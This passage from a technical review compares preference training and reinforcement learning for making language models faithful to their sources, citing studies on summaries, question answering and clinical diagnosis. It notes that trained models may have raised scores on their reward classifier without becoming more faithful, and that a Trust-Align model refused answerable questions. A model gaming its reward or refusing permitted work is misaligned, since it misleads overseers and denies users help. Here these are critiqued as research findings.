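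A second faithfulness measure, FactCC, gave a different ranking. On TL;DR, GPT-J scored 64.2 after SFT and 72.1 after MPO, but 76.6 after SFT on the preferred summaries alone. The last model apparently returned a summary for only two thirds of the posts, but with greedy decoding it summarized almost all of them and still scored 5 points higher than MPO on FactCC. Imitating the preferred summaries may therefore explain more of the gain than it appears to with AlignScore.

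Choi and colleagues picked 50 cases in which AlignScore favoured MPO and 50 in which it favoured DPO trained on human preferences. Human judges chose MPO in 51 of the 100 cases, but because of how the cases were picked, this is not evidence of a tie. The judges' agreement with AlignScore, in 69 of the 100 cases, is more useful.

Song and colleagues compared DPO with five kinds of SFT, all starting from the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. One kind trained the model on human-written summaries, and the other four trained it on the model-written summaries that scored highest, either overall or on a single quality. In the table, "untrained" means the instruction-tuned model without further training. Completeness is the share of key facts covered, and conciseness is the share of sentences that contain a key fact. The last column measures how much of the wording does not come from the source.

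| Training | Faithfulness (%) | Completeness (%) | Conciseness (%) | New wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 86.4 | 58.3 | 45.0 | 69.6 |
| SFT, human-written | 77.4 | 49.6 | 66.6 | 51.6 |
| SFT, best overall | 89.4 | 55.1 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| SFT, most faithful | 90.3 | 54.5 | 53.6 | 55.9 |
| SFT, most complete | 87.1 | 59.7 | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| SFT, most concise | 87.4 | 48.3 | 63.2 | 48.8 |
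| DPO | 93.1 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

SFT on the most faithful summaries raised faithfulness by 3.9 points but lowered completeness by 3.8 points, and the model copied much more. DPO improved both with almost no extra copying. It scored 15.7 points higher on faithfulness than SFT on human-written summaries, 6.7 higher than no training, and 2.8 higher than the best SFT version.

The 2.8-point lead is the fairest of these figures, but the comparison still favoured DPO. It ran for 6,000 steps, compared with 3,000 for SFT, and used many pairs per document, while SFT used one summary. The model that supplied the training signal, Llama 3 70B, also scored these results. With GPT-4o as the scorer, DPO's gain over the untrained model fell from 6.7 points to 3.7. Human annotators, who checked 70 summaries per model, found a gain of 7.8 points. Neither GPT-4o nor the annotators scored the SFT versions.

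The training method also mattered. Song and colleagues used the same pairs to train a reward model for PPO, and faithfulness fell to 84.2%. They think the reward model, which had only 8 billion parameters, was too inaccurate.

### Smaller models and less faithful models

Lakara and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 and had GPT-4o score the summaries. GPT-4o had played no part in making the pairs.

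| Model | Faithfulness (%): untrained / SFT / DPO | Completeness (1 to 5): untrained / SFT / DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 72 / 73 / 77 | 2.57 / 2.54 / 2.66 |
| 1.5B | 81 / 84 / 86 | 3.22 / 3.15 / 3.20 |
| 3B | 91 / 93 / 93 | 3.30 / 3.52 / 3.43 |
| 7B | 95 / 96 / 96 | 3.30 / 3.79 / 3.80 |

DPO's lead over SFT shrank from 4 points in the smallest model (0.5B) to zero in the two largest. Even the 4-point lead is uncertain, because the DPO score has a standard deviation of 4 points. Another table in the paper also lists the 0.5B model at 75% after SFT (74% untrained), which would reduce the lead to 2 points.

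Lakara and colleagues conclude that DPO helps small models most, but the larger models in their data were also more faithful before DPO, and the 7B model had only 5 points left to gain. Song and colleagues' results suggest that both size and initial faithfulness matter. Llama 3 70B started at 93.1% and gained just 1.9 points from DPO. Gemma 2B started at 55.8% and had far more room to improve than Llama 3 8B, but it gained slightly less (5.5 points versus 6.7). Gemma 2B's outputs on long documents were sometimes gibberish, so DPO may have had few good summaries to reinforce.

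### 74% fewer hallucinations, or 48%?

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Kuthpadi Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Its models turn a doctor's account of a hospital stay into a summary for the patient. To make each preference pair, the model writes a draft, a detector marks possible errors, and the model revises the draft. This repeats until the detector finds nothing or the process reaches a set limit. The final revision becomes the preferred summary and the original draft the rejected one. The best DPO model used MedCat, a detector that compares the medical terms in the summary with those in the source.

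Clinicians who did not know which model had written each summary then marked the hallucinations. For Llama 3.1 8B, they found:

| Version | Hallucinations | Of these, contradictions of the source | Relevance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29 | 8 | 3.23 |
| Untrained, revising with MedCat | 25 | 1 | 4.13 |
| SFT on doctors' summaries | 57 | 7 | 3.03 |
| DPO on detector-guided pairs | 15 | 8 | 3.90 |

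The DPO model produced 15 hallucinations, compared with 57 for the SFT model and 29 for the untrained model. That is 74% fewer than the SFT model, but only 48% fewer than the untrained model. The 48% is the better measure of progress because SFT had added 28 hallucinations.

SFT probably did so badly because of its training examples. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), who created the benchmark, had two medical experts check 100 of the doctors' summaries. The experts found 286 facts that the hospital account did not support. These were usually things the doctors knew but the account left out, not mistakes. But a model that imitates these summaries learns to state things it has no way of knowing.

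Cleaner training examples would have made SFT a stronger baseline. Hegselmann and colleagues removed the unsupported facts from those 100 summaries by hand and fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on the result. The model averaged 1.55 hallucinations per summary, compared with 2.60 after SFT on the original summaries, and missed about the same number of key facts. If cleaning helped Llama 3.1 8B as much, its SFT count would fall from 57 to about 34, and DPO's count would be 56% lower than SFT's instead of 74% lower.

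The test set was probably tiny. Kuthpadi Seethakantha and colleagues don't give its size, but *Medical Expert Annotations of Unsupported Facts in Doctor-Written and LLM-Generated Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark contains only 20 patients, each with summaries from five models. The clinicians' average quality ratings also all match multiples of 1/40 after rounding, as they would if two clinicians each rated 20 summaries. In that case, the SFT model averaged 2.85 hallucinations per summary, almost the same as the doctors' rate of 2.86 unsupported facts.

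With so few patients, the improvement over the untrained model could be due to chance. If hallucinations occurred independently, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 29 to 15 about 5% of the time. But hallucinations cluster, with many in some summaries and none in others. If they cluster as much as in Hegselmann and colleagues' Llama 2 summaries, the probability is closer to 20%. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 57 and 15.

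The paper doesn't indicate that DPO started from the SFT model. The two were probably parallel runs from the instruction-tuned Llama, so the 74% does not measure what DPO would add after SFT. The paper also labels the DPO result "best" without showing the other versions. If the team chose it using the same patients, the count of 15 probably makes DPO look slightly better than it is.

MedCat, the detector used in training, was not used to score the summaries, which matters because it detects hallucinations poorly. When Hegselmann and colleagues tested it on model-written summaries, only 3.4% of the passages it flagged were hallucinations, and it found only 20% of the hallucinations present. The revision prompt also includes an instruction to keep flagged text that is accurate, so the model's own checking may have supplied much of the useful signal.

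It is not clear what the DPO model learned from the revisions. On the test patients, revising with MedCat cut contradictions from 8 to 1 but raised unsupported facts from 21 to 24. DPO instead cut unsupported facts from 21 to 7 and left contradictions at 8. The training pairs may have differed from the test revisions, or these small counts may be misleading.

The results for smaller models are mixed. DPO reduced hallucinations from 26 to 13 in Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 15 to 13 in Gemma 3 4B. Gemma had already matched the trained Llama 3.1 8B before DPO. Only one clinician counted the hallucinations, and there was no SFT comparison. In Hegselmann and colleagues' study, both experts independently marked only 59% of the hallucinations in model-written summaries, so counts by one person are quite uncertain.

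### What the four studies show together

DPO was usually at least as faithful as the best SFT version, but the margin was small when the SFT version was good. The margin was −2.6 to +4.3 AlignScore points in Choi and colleagues' tests, 2.8 points in Song and colleagues', and 0 to 4 points in Lakara and colleagues'. The clinical study had no good SFT version to compare with. Only Choi and colleagues clearly tested preference training after SFT on the same task, and they used models that are now several generations old.

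None of the four studies held completeness constant, for example by comparing summaries that covered the same key facts, but three measured it or something close to it. In Song and colleagues' study, completeness rose from 58.3% to 61.4% with DPO. In Lakara and colleagues' study, it changed little between SFT and DPO. In the clinical benchmark, the relevance rating, which depends on how many key facts a summary misses, rose from 3.23 to 3.90. Shorter or less informative summaries therefore don't seem to explain the gains in these three studies. Choi and colleagues did not measure completeness, and when they repeated MPO for three rounds, copying increased along with faithfulness.

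Completeness may have held up because the pairs used to train Song and colleagues' main DPO model rewarded an average of faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. With pairs that rewarded only faithfulness, faithfulness reached 94.2% and completeness fell by only 0.6 points. Pairs that rewarded only completeness lowered faithfulness by 1.8 points, and pairs that rewarded only conciseness lowered completeness by 9 points.

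## Does preference training make question answering follow its sources?

Preference training can make a model much more likely to follow a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. When the passage is true, the gains on short questions are only a few points. Several studies compared DPO with weak SFT or no SFT. Where the SFT was good, DPO added about 3 to 5 points on average.

### One pair in full

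In the usual recipe, the preferred answer follows the supplied passage, and the rejected one follows the model's memory or adds unsupported material. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, made such pairs from false passages. They took a true fact, for example that the film *Gully Boy* comes from India, and had GPT-4 write a short description containing it. A program then replaced "India" with "United States of America". The question asks for the currency of the film's country of origin, and templates produce the two answers (slightly reworded here):

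- **Preferred:** Gully Boy comes from the United States. The currency of the United States is the dollar.
- **Rejected:** Gully Boy comes from India. The currency of India is the rupee.

The opening words are the same, so they cancel out of the DPO loss. Once the model has written "India", the rupee follows almost automatically, so the loss depends mostly on the choice of country. Suppose the model gives the United States a probability of 0.2 and India 0.7 before training, and 0.6 and 0.2 afterwards. With $\beta = 0.1$, the term inside the logistic function is

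$$0.1 \times \left[\ln\frac{0.6}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.2}{0.7}\right] \approx 0.24$$

and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58.

SFT on the preferred answer should push the model the same way. It raises the probability of "the United States", and most of that increase has to come from "India", which held 0.7 of the remaining 0.8. Training on the contrast between the two answers therefore adds less here than in a summary, where probability is spread over many different wordings.

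The program's replacements are crude. The altered passage describes the film as "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", apparently because the program treated "in" as the country code for India. A model might learn to follow only passages that look like this.

### Large gains on false passages

Bi and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models and tested them on ConFiQA, the conflict test they built in the same way as the training pairs. The table shows how often each model gave the passage's answer, in percent:

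| Model | Simple questions: start / SFT / DPO | Multi-step questions | Several conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 / 63.2 / 92.3 | 45.4 / 46.7 / 54.3 | 38.8 / 39.3 / 52.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 / 36.9 / 69.7 | 30.6 / 32.7 / 54.6 | 21.7 / 23.5 / 48.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 / 39.4 / 78.6 | 21.7 / 22.1 / 48.7 | 14.1 / 13.8 / 46.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 / 24.8 / 74.3 | 21.7 / 21.9 / 61.2 | 10.0 / 11.5 / 54.9 |

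DPO gained between 9 and 50 points over the starting models. The paper's headline range of 35% to 280% comes from averaging relative gains, which gives a lot of weight to gains from low starting scores. Qwen2's rise from 10.0 to 54.9, for example, counts as a gain of 449% in the average.

Bi and colleagues' comparison of DPO with SFT is hard to believe. SFT on the preferred answers changed the scores by between −0.3 and +2.1 points. They conclude that SFT fails to generalise, but their SFT models hardly changed even on the kind of questions they were trained on. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, SFT models trained with sources scored 12 to 21 points higher on a conflict test than those trained without them. The most likely explanation is that Bi and colleagues' SFT used too few steps or too low a learning rate, but their paper reports neither. Their results show that DPO works but don't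 establish that it works better than SFT.

Changing the prompt also worked surprisingly well for one of the four models. Bi and colleagues presented the passage as something Bob had said and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". With this prompt, Llama 2 without DPO training came within about 2 points of the DPO version on the two harder parts of ConFiQA. For the other three models, DPO kept a lead of at least 15 points.

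The gains carried over to conflict tests built by other teams. On Natural Questions passages with altered answers, the four models' scores rose from 51–61% to 89–98%. On MQuAKE, where the prompt supplies a one-line edit such as a new citizenship for Jared Kushner, they gained 5 to 21 points when given one worked example. These tests use a different format, but a model still scores well on both by repeating something false.

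When the models were given no passage, their scores on three versions of TruthfulQA changed by between −2.2 and +0.7 points, so they had lost little factual knowledge. Training had mainly made them follow the prompt more. Yan, Liu and Ling (2025) point out in *RPO* that models struggle to judge whether a retrieved passage is correct when it conflicts with their memory. Context-DPO does not teach that judgement, because the preferred answer in every pair is the one that agrees with the passage. A model trained this way may therefore follow an incorrect search result as readily as a correct one.

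### Pairs that the model makes itself

In *SSFO* (Self-Supervised Faithfulness Optimization), Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs from the model's own answers, without false passages, human labels or a stronger model. They took 900 questions with passages from MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries. The model answered each question once with the passage, which gave the preferred answer, and once without it, which gave the rejected answer. After the team discarded replies such as "I don't know", about 800 pairs remained. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the first answer over the second, with the passage in the prompt for both.

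Tang and colleagues also tested Context-DPO, including on ordinary passages that mostly agree with the facts, which Bi and colleagues had not done. These are the results for Llama 3 8B. The first four rows show accuracy, and the last two show the share of long answers that GPT-4 judged faithful:

| Test | What the prompt supplies | Start | Context-DPO | SSFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | Passage with a false answer | 73.5 | 82.8 | 81.2 |
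| MemoTrap | Request to end a proverb the wrong way | 73.6 | 72.9 | 76.3 |
| NQ-Open | Ordinary passage | 80.2 | 82.9 | 84.4 |
| SQuAD | Ordinary passage | 88.2 | 89.9 | 89.0 |
| ELI5 | Ordinary passages | 59.8 | 66.4 | 71.4 |
| WikiPassageQA | Ordinary passages | 75.3 | 76.1 | 75.7 |

Context-DPO improved the use of true passages, but much less than the use of false ones. Across the three models Tang and colleagues tested, it added 0.8 to 2.7 points on NQ-Open and SQuAD, compared with 2.8 to 11.9 on NQ-Swap. On the proverbs, the change ranged from −1.1 to +1.2. Goyal and colleagues saw the same pattern with SFT, where training on examples with swapped names helped on altered biographies but not on altered quotations.

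SSFO's gains were broader. It improved all three models on all six tests, and Llama 3 also gained about 5 points in Spanish and 6 in Chinese after training only in English. But the short-answer tests accept an output if the reference answer appears anywhere in it, which favours copying from the passage. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model is asked what cultural imperialism is often called and repeats the passage's definition almost word for word. Tang and colleagues correctly label this answer faithful, but it answers the question poorly. They do not report how much the trained models copy.

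### Why a few hundred pairs may be enough

SSFO reached 85% of its total gain with only 400 to 500 pairs. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the same model writing both answers in each pair, so it doesn't have to learn another writer's style during training. This is plausible, though they did not test it by holding the questions fixed and changing only who wrote the answers.

Pan and colleagues' analysis suggests a second reason. In the version of DPO they studied, the model wrote the rejected answers, so their effect on the first training step averaged to zero and DPO behaved much like SFT. In SSFO, the model generates the preferred answer with the passage in view, so it is the preferred answer's effect that averages to roughly zero. The average isn't exactly zero because the team sampled at a low temperature and discarded some replies. Almost all of the initial signal therefore comes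 from the rejected answer, and training begins by making that memory-based answer less likely. The model can already answer from the passage, so it has little else to learn.

SFT on SSFO's preferred answers would give the model almost nothing to learn at first, since it would be imitating itself. A fairer control would train on good answers to the same questions from people or a stronger model. Tang and colleagues ran neither experiment. Their nearest comparison is ChatQA, a Llama 3 8B model instruction-tuned to answer from documents. It scored 67.7 on NQ-Swap, below the ordinary instruction-tuned model. But ChatQA was trained on different data, about 30,000 examples, so the comparison does not show what DPO added.

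Tang and colleagues found that the preferred answer also became less likely during training, as DPO allows, though more slowly than the rejected one. To explain where the probability went, they use an approximation. With $x$ for the question, $c$ for the passage and $w_z$ for the output vector of a possible next token $z$, it is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x, c) \;\propto\; w_z \cdot (w_{\text{passage}} - w_{\text{memory}})$$

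The two vectors in brackets belong to the token supported by the passage and the token recalled from memory. If they were $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the passage's token would get a score of $+1$, the remembered token $-1$, and an unrelated token with vector $(0, 0)$ would get 0. Probability would therefore move from the remembered token to the passage's token, even if the exact wording of the preferred answer became less likely.

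The measurements on MemoTrap are better evidence, because real vectors may not line up so neatly. In one MemoTrap prompt, the model must end "If you want a thing done right, do it" with the word "right". After training, words like "right" were more probable and memorized endings like "yourself" were less probable, while the rest of the vocabulary barely changed. Giving the rejected answer 1.5 times its normal weight in the loss raised accuracy on MemoTrap from 76.2% to 78.3%, which also suggests that most of the useful signal comes from the rejected answer.

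### Realistic errors for long answers

Errors in long answers rarely consist of a single swapped name. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, produced more natural errors by interfering with retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy information from the context. Switching off the 100 strongest retrieval heads in Llama 2 7B Chat lowered its faithfulness from 80% to 36%, while switching off 100 other heads lowered it only to 77%. The resulting errors resembled the model's usual ones. In both sets, about half of the bad answers mixed supported and invented material, and over a third were entirely invented.

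The team collected damaged answers to 5,677 questions and paired them with faithful answers from Llama 3.1 70B. Their main method is a form of SFT that trains on both kinds of answer, each with a marker saying which kind it is. At test time, the prompt includes the marker for faithful answers. They also tried ordinary DPO, starting from a model that had already been through SFT on the faithful answers, which makes this a true test of a later stage. The scores are averages over five sets of long-answer questions:

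| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on faithful answers | 73.0 | 74.4 |
| The same SFT, then DPO | 76.8 | 79.8 |
| SFT on both kinds, with markers | 80.0 | 80.4 |

DPO scored 3.8 and 5.4 points higher than plain SFT, but SFT with markers did even better, especially in the smaller model. This suggests the unfaithful examples matter more than the DPO loss. Their realism matters too. When Huang and colleagues trained with markers on answers containing swapped names or relations, scores were at most 1 point above plain SFT. Lakara and colleagues' smallest summarisation model likewise gained nothing from training on false entities alone.

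The benchmark uses real documents that contain enough information to answer, so these gains do not come from following false sources. The gains also carried over to new kinds of question. DPO barely changed the score on CLAPNQ, whose questions come from the same collection as the training questions, but added about 6 points on ExpertQA, where experts in 32 fields wrote the questions.

The preferred answers came from a much stronger model than the rejected ones, so DPO could also have learned differences in style. Huang and colleagues didn't run a control that continued SFT for the same two extra passes through the data that DPO had. They also give only faithfulness scores for the DPO models, so we can't tell whether those models' answers became less complete. With SFT with markers, the 7B model's coverage of the key claims on one test fell from 47.9% to 43.1%.

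### Learning to decline

All the tests so far supply a passage with an answer in it. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) introduces Trust-Align, which also covers documents that don't contain one. Its 19,000 preference pairs come from three question sets: ASQA (ambiguous factual questions), QAMPARI (questions with many answers) and ELI5 (requests for simple explanations). If the five supplied documents support at least one of the known correct claims, the preferred answer states the supported claims with citations; otherwise, it is a refusal. The rejected answers are real mistakes by a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, including needless refusals and wrong citations.

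Trust-Score is the average of three F1 scores: one for correct claims that the documents support, one for citations, and one for deciding when to answer. The third score is the average of an F1 for answering and an F1 for refusing. On ASQA, 610 of 948 questions are answerable, so a model that answers every question has a precision of 0.643 and a recall of 1 for answering, which gives an F1 of 0.783. Its F1 for refusing is 0, so its third score is 39.15 out of 100.

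Song, Sim and colleagues report SFT and DPO separately for nine models. Here are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Test | Trust-Score: prompting only / SFT / DPO | Answerable (%) | Answered (%): SFT / DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 39.4 / 66.5 / 69.2 | 64.3 | 69.0 / 56.4 |
| QAMPARI | 24.9 / 51.0 / 55.0 | 29.5 | 24.2 / 22.4 |
| ELI5 | 14.7 / 44.8 / 44.9 | 20.7 | 23.6 / 15.5 |

SFT alone produced most of the improvement over the prompted model, including 27 of the 30 points on ASQA. The prompted model was easy to beat because it declined almost every question. Across all nine models and three tests, DPO scored 2.6 points higher than SFT on average, with differences ranging from −2.0 to +6.7. The paper describes the SFT models as having "only SFT applied", which suggests that DPO training started from them, but its main text does not confirm this.

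Some of DPO's lead may come from answering fewer questions. The citation score counts only the questions a model answers, so skipping hard ones can raise it. DPO models answered fewer questions than SFT models in 18 of the 27 cases. For Llama 3 8B on ASQA, the citation score rose from 81.0 to 88.3, while the score for deciding when to answer fell slightly.

The refusal examples were still needed. Without unanswerable questions in its training data, Llama 3 8B answered every question on ASQA, and its Trust-Score fell from 69.2 to 59.0. Training also improved on prompting on ExpertQA, which supplied no training data, raising the score from 38.3 to 54.9. But the open models have no SFT scores on that test, so DPO's advantage over SFT may not carry over. The trained Llama 3 8B answered only 16% of the ExpertQA questions, although the scores of models that answered everything imply that about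 31% were answerable.

That caution can hurt performance on other tasks. Tang and colleagues tested the Trust-Align version of Llama 3 8B on SQuAD, where the passage always contains the answer. It scored 50.9%, compared with 88.2% for the ordinary instruction-tuned model. When asked to classify a short biography and list the people and places in it, the Trust-Align model replied that it could not find an answer in the search results.

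## Does reinforcement learning with a faithfulness reward work?

In recent studies, models trained by reinforcement learning with a faithfulness reward were more faithful than models trained with SFT. But the SFT baselines were often weak, and in one of these studies, DPO with a faithfulness signal roughly matched or beat GRPO on four of five models.

Reinforcement learning for faithfulness predates GRPO. In 2022, DeepMind used human preferences to train GopherCite to support its answers with quotes from web pages. In 2023, Roit and colleagues trained summarisation models with an NLI classifier's entailment score as the reward, which removed the need for human judgements. *A Grounded Preference Model for LLM Alignment* (Naseem, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also avoided human annotators by training a preference model on existing entailment data and synthetic examples, then using its scores as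 the reward in PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers were much better grounded after this training. More recent studies mostly use GRPO, with rewards that combine several signals.

### Checking a diagnosis against the patient's record

Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, gave models the records of intensive-care patients, without the doctors' conclusions, and asked for five ranked heart diagnoses. Each diagnosis came with a paragraph of reasoning. The team scored how well the record supports that reasoning in four steps:

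1. Split the record into sections, such as the physical exam, the imaging reports and the ECG, and add the patient's main complaint and recent history to each one.
2. Run an NLI classifier on the reasoning once per section. The score is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, so it lies between −1 and +1.
3. Keep only the score furthest from zero, with its sign.
4. Average the result over the top three diagnoses.

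Scoring the sections separately keeps the input short enough for the classifier and stops one relevant finding from getting lost in a long record. With $r_g$ for the final average, the full reward is

$$r = r_f + r_c + 2 \cdot \frac{r_g + 1}{2}$$

where $r_f$ is 1 if the output has the right format and 0 otherwise, and $r_c$ is the share of the top three diagnoses that match the hospital's own.

Suppose the first diagnosis is heart failure, and its reasoning scores +0.15 against the exam, +0.80 against the imaging and −0.30 against the ECG. The program keeps +0.80. If the other two diagnoses score +0.60 and −0.50, then $r_g$ is 0.30. With the right format and two correct diagnoses out of three, the reward is 1 + 0.67 + 1.30 = 2.97 out of a possible 4.

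This design ignores the contradiction from the ECG and would still ignore it at −0.79. It also lets good grounding offset wrong diagnoses. Three wrong diagnoses with perfect grounding earn a reward of 3, the same as three correct diagnoses that the record neither supports nor contradicts.

Tamo and colleagues trained on data from 3,700 patients and tested on data from 1,000 others. For SFT, they had eight models write answers and kept 4,534 in which at least two of the top three diagnoses were correct and supported. For DPO, they paired the best-grounded of the eight answers with the worst-grounded one, regardless of which was correct. They also tried two methods that need no training, Self-RAG, in which the model looks up more evidence when it is unsure, and self-consistency, in which it combines ten answers.

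In the table, the first number is faithfulness, which here means the percentage of correct diagnoses with a grounding score above 0.5. The second is F1, a measure of diagnostic accuracy, also in percent.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.5 / 37.0 | 56.6 / 38.2 | 66.0 / 44.2 | 56.3 / 46.5 | 63.1 / 52.2 |
| Self-RAG | 59.6 / 36.5 | 62.7 / 39.4 | 70.4 / 46.5 | 52.9 / 47.0 | 54.3 / 53.3 |
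| Self-consistency | 71.8 / 39.3 | 60.7 / 34.8 | 75.3 / 41.9 | 59.7 / 41.0 | 68.7 / 48.6 |
| SFT | 67.0 / 49.1 | 61.4 / 47.2 | 47.3 / 39.9 | 47.3 / 33.8 | 45.7 / 36.6 |
| DPO | 82.2 / 38.7 | 76.7 / 39.7 | 86.4 / 46.3 | 65.6 / 47.9 | 77.7 / 53.1 |
| GRPO | 87.5 / 54.5 | 76.1 / 53.9 | 76.4 / 46.8 | 65.9 / 49.3 | 69.0 / 54.9 |

GRPO beat SFT on both faithfulness and F1 for all five models. Compared with DPO, it was clearly more faithful only on the smallest Llama. DPO was more faithful by 10.0 points on Gemma 4B and 8.7 on Gemma 27B, and the two methods were within a point on the other two models. GRPO had a higher F1 than DPO on every model, by about 15 points on the Llamas and 0.5 to 1.8 on the Gemmas. But the DPO pairs contained no information about correctness, so the F1 gap is weak evidence about the algorithms themselves. Training DPO on pairs chosen for both grounding and correctness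 would have made a fairer comparison.

Faithfulness is the share of correct diagnoses that are supported, so it can fall when a model gets more diagnoses right. Llama 3B's faithfulness fell after SFT, even though the share of all its diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose from 31.8% to 41.3%, because correct but unsupported diagnoses increased even faster.

SFT hurt the Gemma models. Tamo and colleagues write that Gemma 27B's F1 remained similar, but their table shows a fall from 52.2 to 36.6. The length limit on training examples may partly explain this. They capped SFT examples at 2,048 tokens, while DPO allowed 8,192 and GRPO allowed 6,144 for the prompt alone. If many patient records were longer than the SFT limit, the cap would have cut off the answers the model was supposed to learn. This can't be the whole explanation, since SFT improved the F1 of both small Llama models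 under the same limit.

The paper's account of DPO doesn't match the table either. Llama 3B's F1 rose slightly, and the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose from 31.8% to 37.9%, but the paper says the model's faithfulness rose mainly because fewer of its predictions remained correct.

The paper doesn't indicate that GRPO started from the SFT model, so the two were probably parallel runs and don't show what GRPO would add after SFT.

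The grounding reward itself clearly mattered. Tamo and colleagues also ran GRPO with rewards for format and correctness alone. Here the first number is the average grounding over all sections, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the second is F1:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO without grounding reward | GRPO with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.3 / 37.0 | 56.4 / 57.5 | 77.0 / 54.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.3 / 44.2 | 39.4 / 49.7 | 54.0 / 46.8 |
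| Gemma 3 12B | 21.5 / 46.5 | 25.8 / 54.2 | 38.0 / 49.3 |

Adding the grounding reward raised grounding by 12 to 21 points and lowered F1 by 3 to 5 points. Rewarding correct diagnoses alone also improved grounding a little, presumably because it is hard to diagnose a patient correctly without using the record.

All these grounding scores come from the classifier that supplied the reward. When Tamo and colleagues rescored the answers with a different classifier, every model still improved, but by less. Faithfulness rose by 1.0 to 15.5 points instead of 5.9 to 19.5. Hallucinations, meaning wrong diagnoses that the record contradicts, fell by 0.3 to 1.8 points instead of 1.5 to 13.4. The paper's headline result, a nearly fivefold drop in hallucinations from 11.6% to 2.4%, therefore depends on the first classifier. Tamo and colleagues think the gains were smaller because the second classifier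 had no biomedical training. That could be right, but the gains would also shrink if the models had partly learned to raise their scores on the first classifier without becoming more faithful.

They repeated the experiment on bar exam questions, comparing GRPO only with untrained models. For Llama 8B, the share of correct answers supported by the supplied legal passage rose from 32.8% to 67.6%. They say the test had 173 questions, but all the percentages they report fit 117. If there were 117, the passage supported 22 of 67 correct answers before training and 48 of 71 afterwards. A gain that large is unlikely to be chance, though they did not use a second classifier for this test.

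### Learning from short answers

A program can check a short answer exactly, which it cannot do for a summary. Si and colleagues therefore trained on short questions and tested whether the benefit carried over to longer texts. Their method, CANOE, starts from facts in Wikidata, a public knowledge base. GPT-4o turned these facts into passages and questions, and the team used 10,000 of them, in four types:

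- **Straightforward (2,000):** The passage states the answer.
- **Reasoning-required (2,000):** The model has to combine two to four facts.
- **Inconsistent (1,000):** The prompt contains several passages in random order, and the model has to find the relevant ones.
- **Counterfactual (5,000):** These look like the other three types, but the passage supports a false answer.

For each question, the model writes out its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. It earns one point for the right format and one if the short answer is exactly right. The third point is a proxy reward for the long answer. The program replaces the passage with the long answer and asks the question again, and the model earns the point if it now gives the right short answer.

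Suppose the question about Passage A is when the Forth Bridge opened. The long answer "It is a railway bridge over the Firth of Forth" gets no reward, because the date is missing. "The Forth Bridge opened on 4 March 1890" gets the reward, but so does "The Forth Bridge, which John Fowler designed for trains and cars, opened on 4 March 1890". The proxy reward checks only that the long answer includes the date, not that the source supports the rest. A long answer that copies the whole passage would also get the reward. Si and colleagues worried about this and tried adding a reward for length, but it made no significant difference.

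The table below compares CANOE with SFT on the same 10,000 questions and with Context-DPO, which trains on pairs built from false passages. The first eight rows show the percentage of outputs that contain the right answer. The last three show the percentage in which MiniCheck, a fact-checking model not used in training, classified every statement as supported.

| Test | Llama 3 8B: start / SFT / Context-DPO / CANOE | Qwen2.5 7B: start / SFT / Context-DPO / CANOE |
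|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA (false passages) | 58.2 / 70.3 / 72.9 / 80.9 | 61.0 / 69.8 / 70.6 / 75.2 |
| CNQ (false passages) | 45.2 / 65.7 / 62.3 / 73.4 | 68.2 / 65.3 / 70.1 / 76.4 |
| FaithEval (false passages, multiple choice) | 52.0 / 43.0 / 37.5 / 74.6 | 56.1 / 50.3 / 45.7 / 70.5 |
| FiQA (true passages) | 59.3 / 59.9 / 59.5 / 84.9 | 68.4 / 76.6 / 78.2 / 83.5 |
| HotpotQA (retrieved passages) | 18.2 / 5.4 / 16.7 / 23.3 | 17.6 / 18.3 / 17.2 / 22.6 |
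| NaturalQA (retrieved passages) | 40.3 / 18.7 / 37.8 / 46.9 | 42.3 / 30.2 / 40.2 / 47.4 |
| TriviaQA (retrieved passages) | 60.2 / 26.3 / 62.3 / 67.3 | 62.3 / 58.2 / 63.2 / 65.7 |
| WebQSP (retrieved passages) | 60.4 / 33.6 / 58.3 / 69.3 | 58.8 / 60.2 / 54.3 / 65.0 |
| XSum (summaries) | 64.2 / 62.2 / 65.2 / 74.4 | 63.4 / 55.2 / 60.2 / 72.4 |
| WikiLarge (simplified texts) | 77.1 / 74.2 / 78.2 / 84.4 | 57.8 / 51.3 / 53.4 / 86.1 |
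| CLAPNQ (long answers) | 58.5 / 55.3 / 59.1 / 64.9 | 61.2 / 57.2 / 62.8 / 65.2 |

CANOE did best on all 11 tests with both models. On XSum, it beat even SCOPE, a preference-training method that the team had trained on XSum articles. SCOPE scored 70.3 there with Llama.

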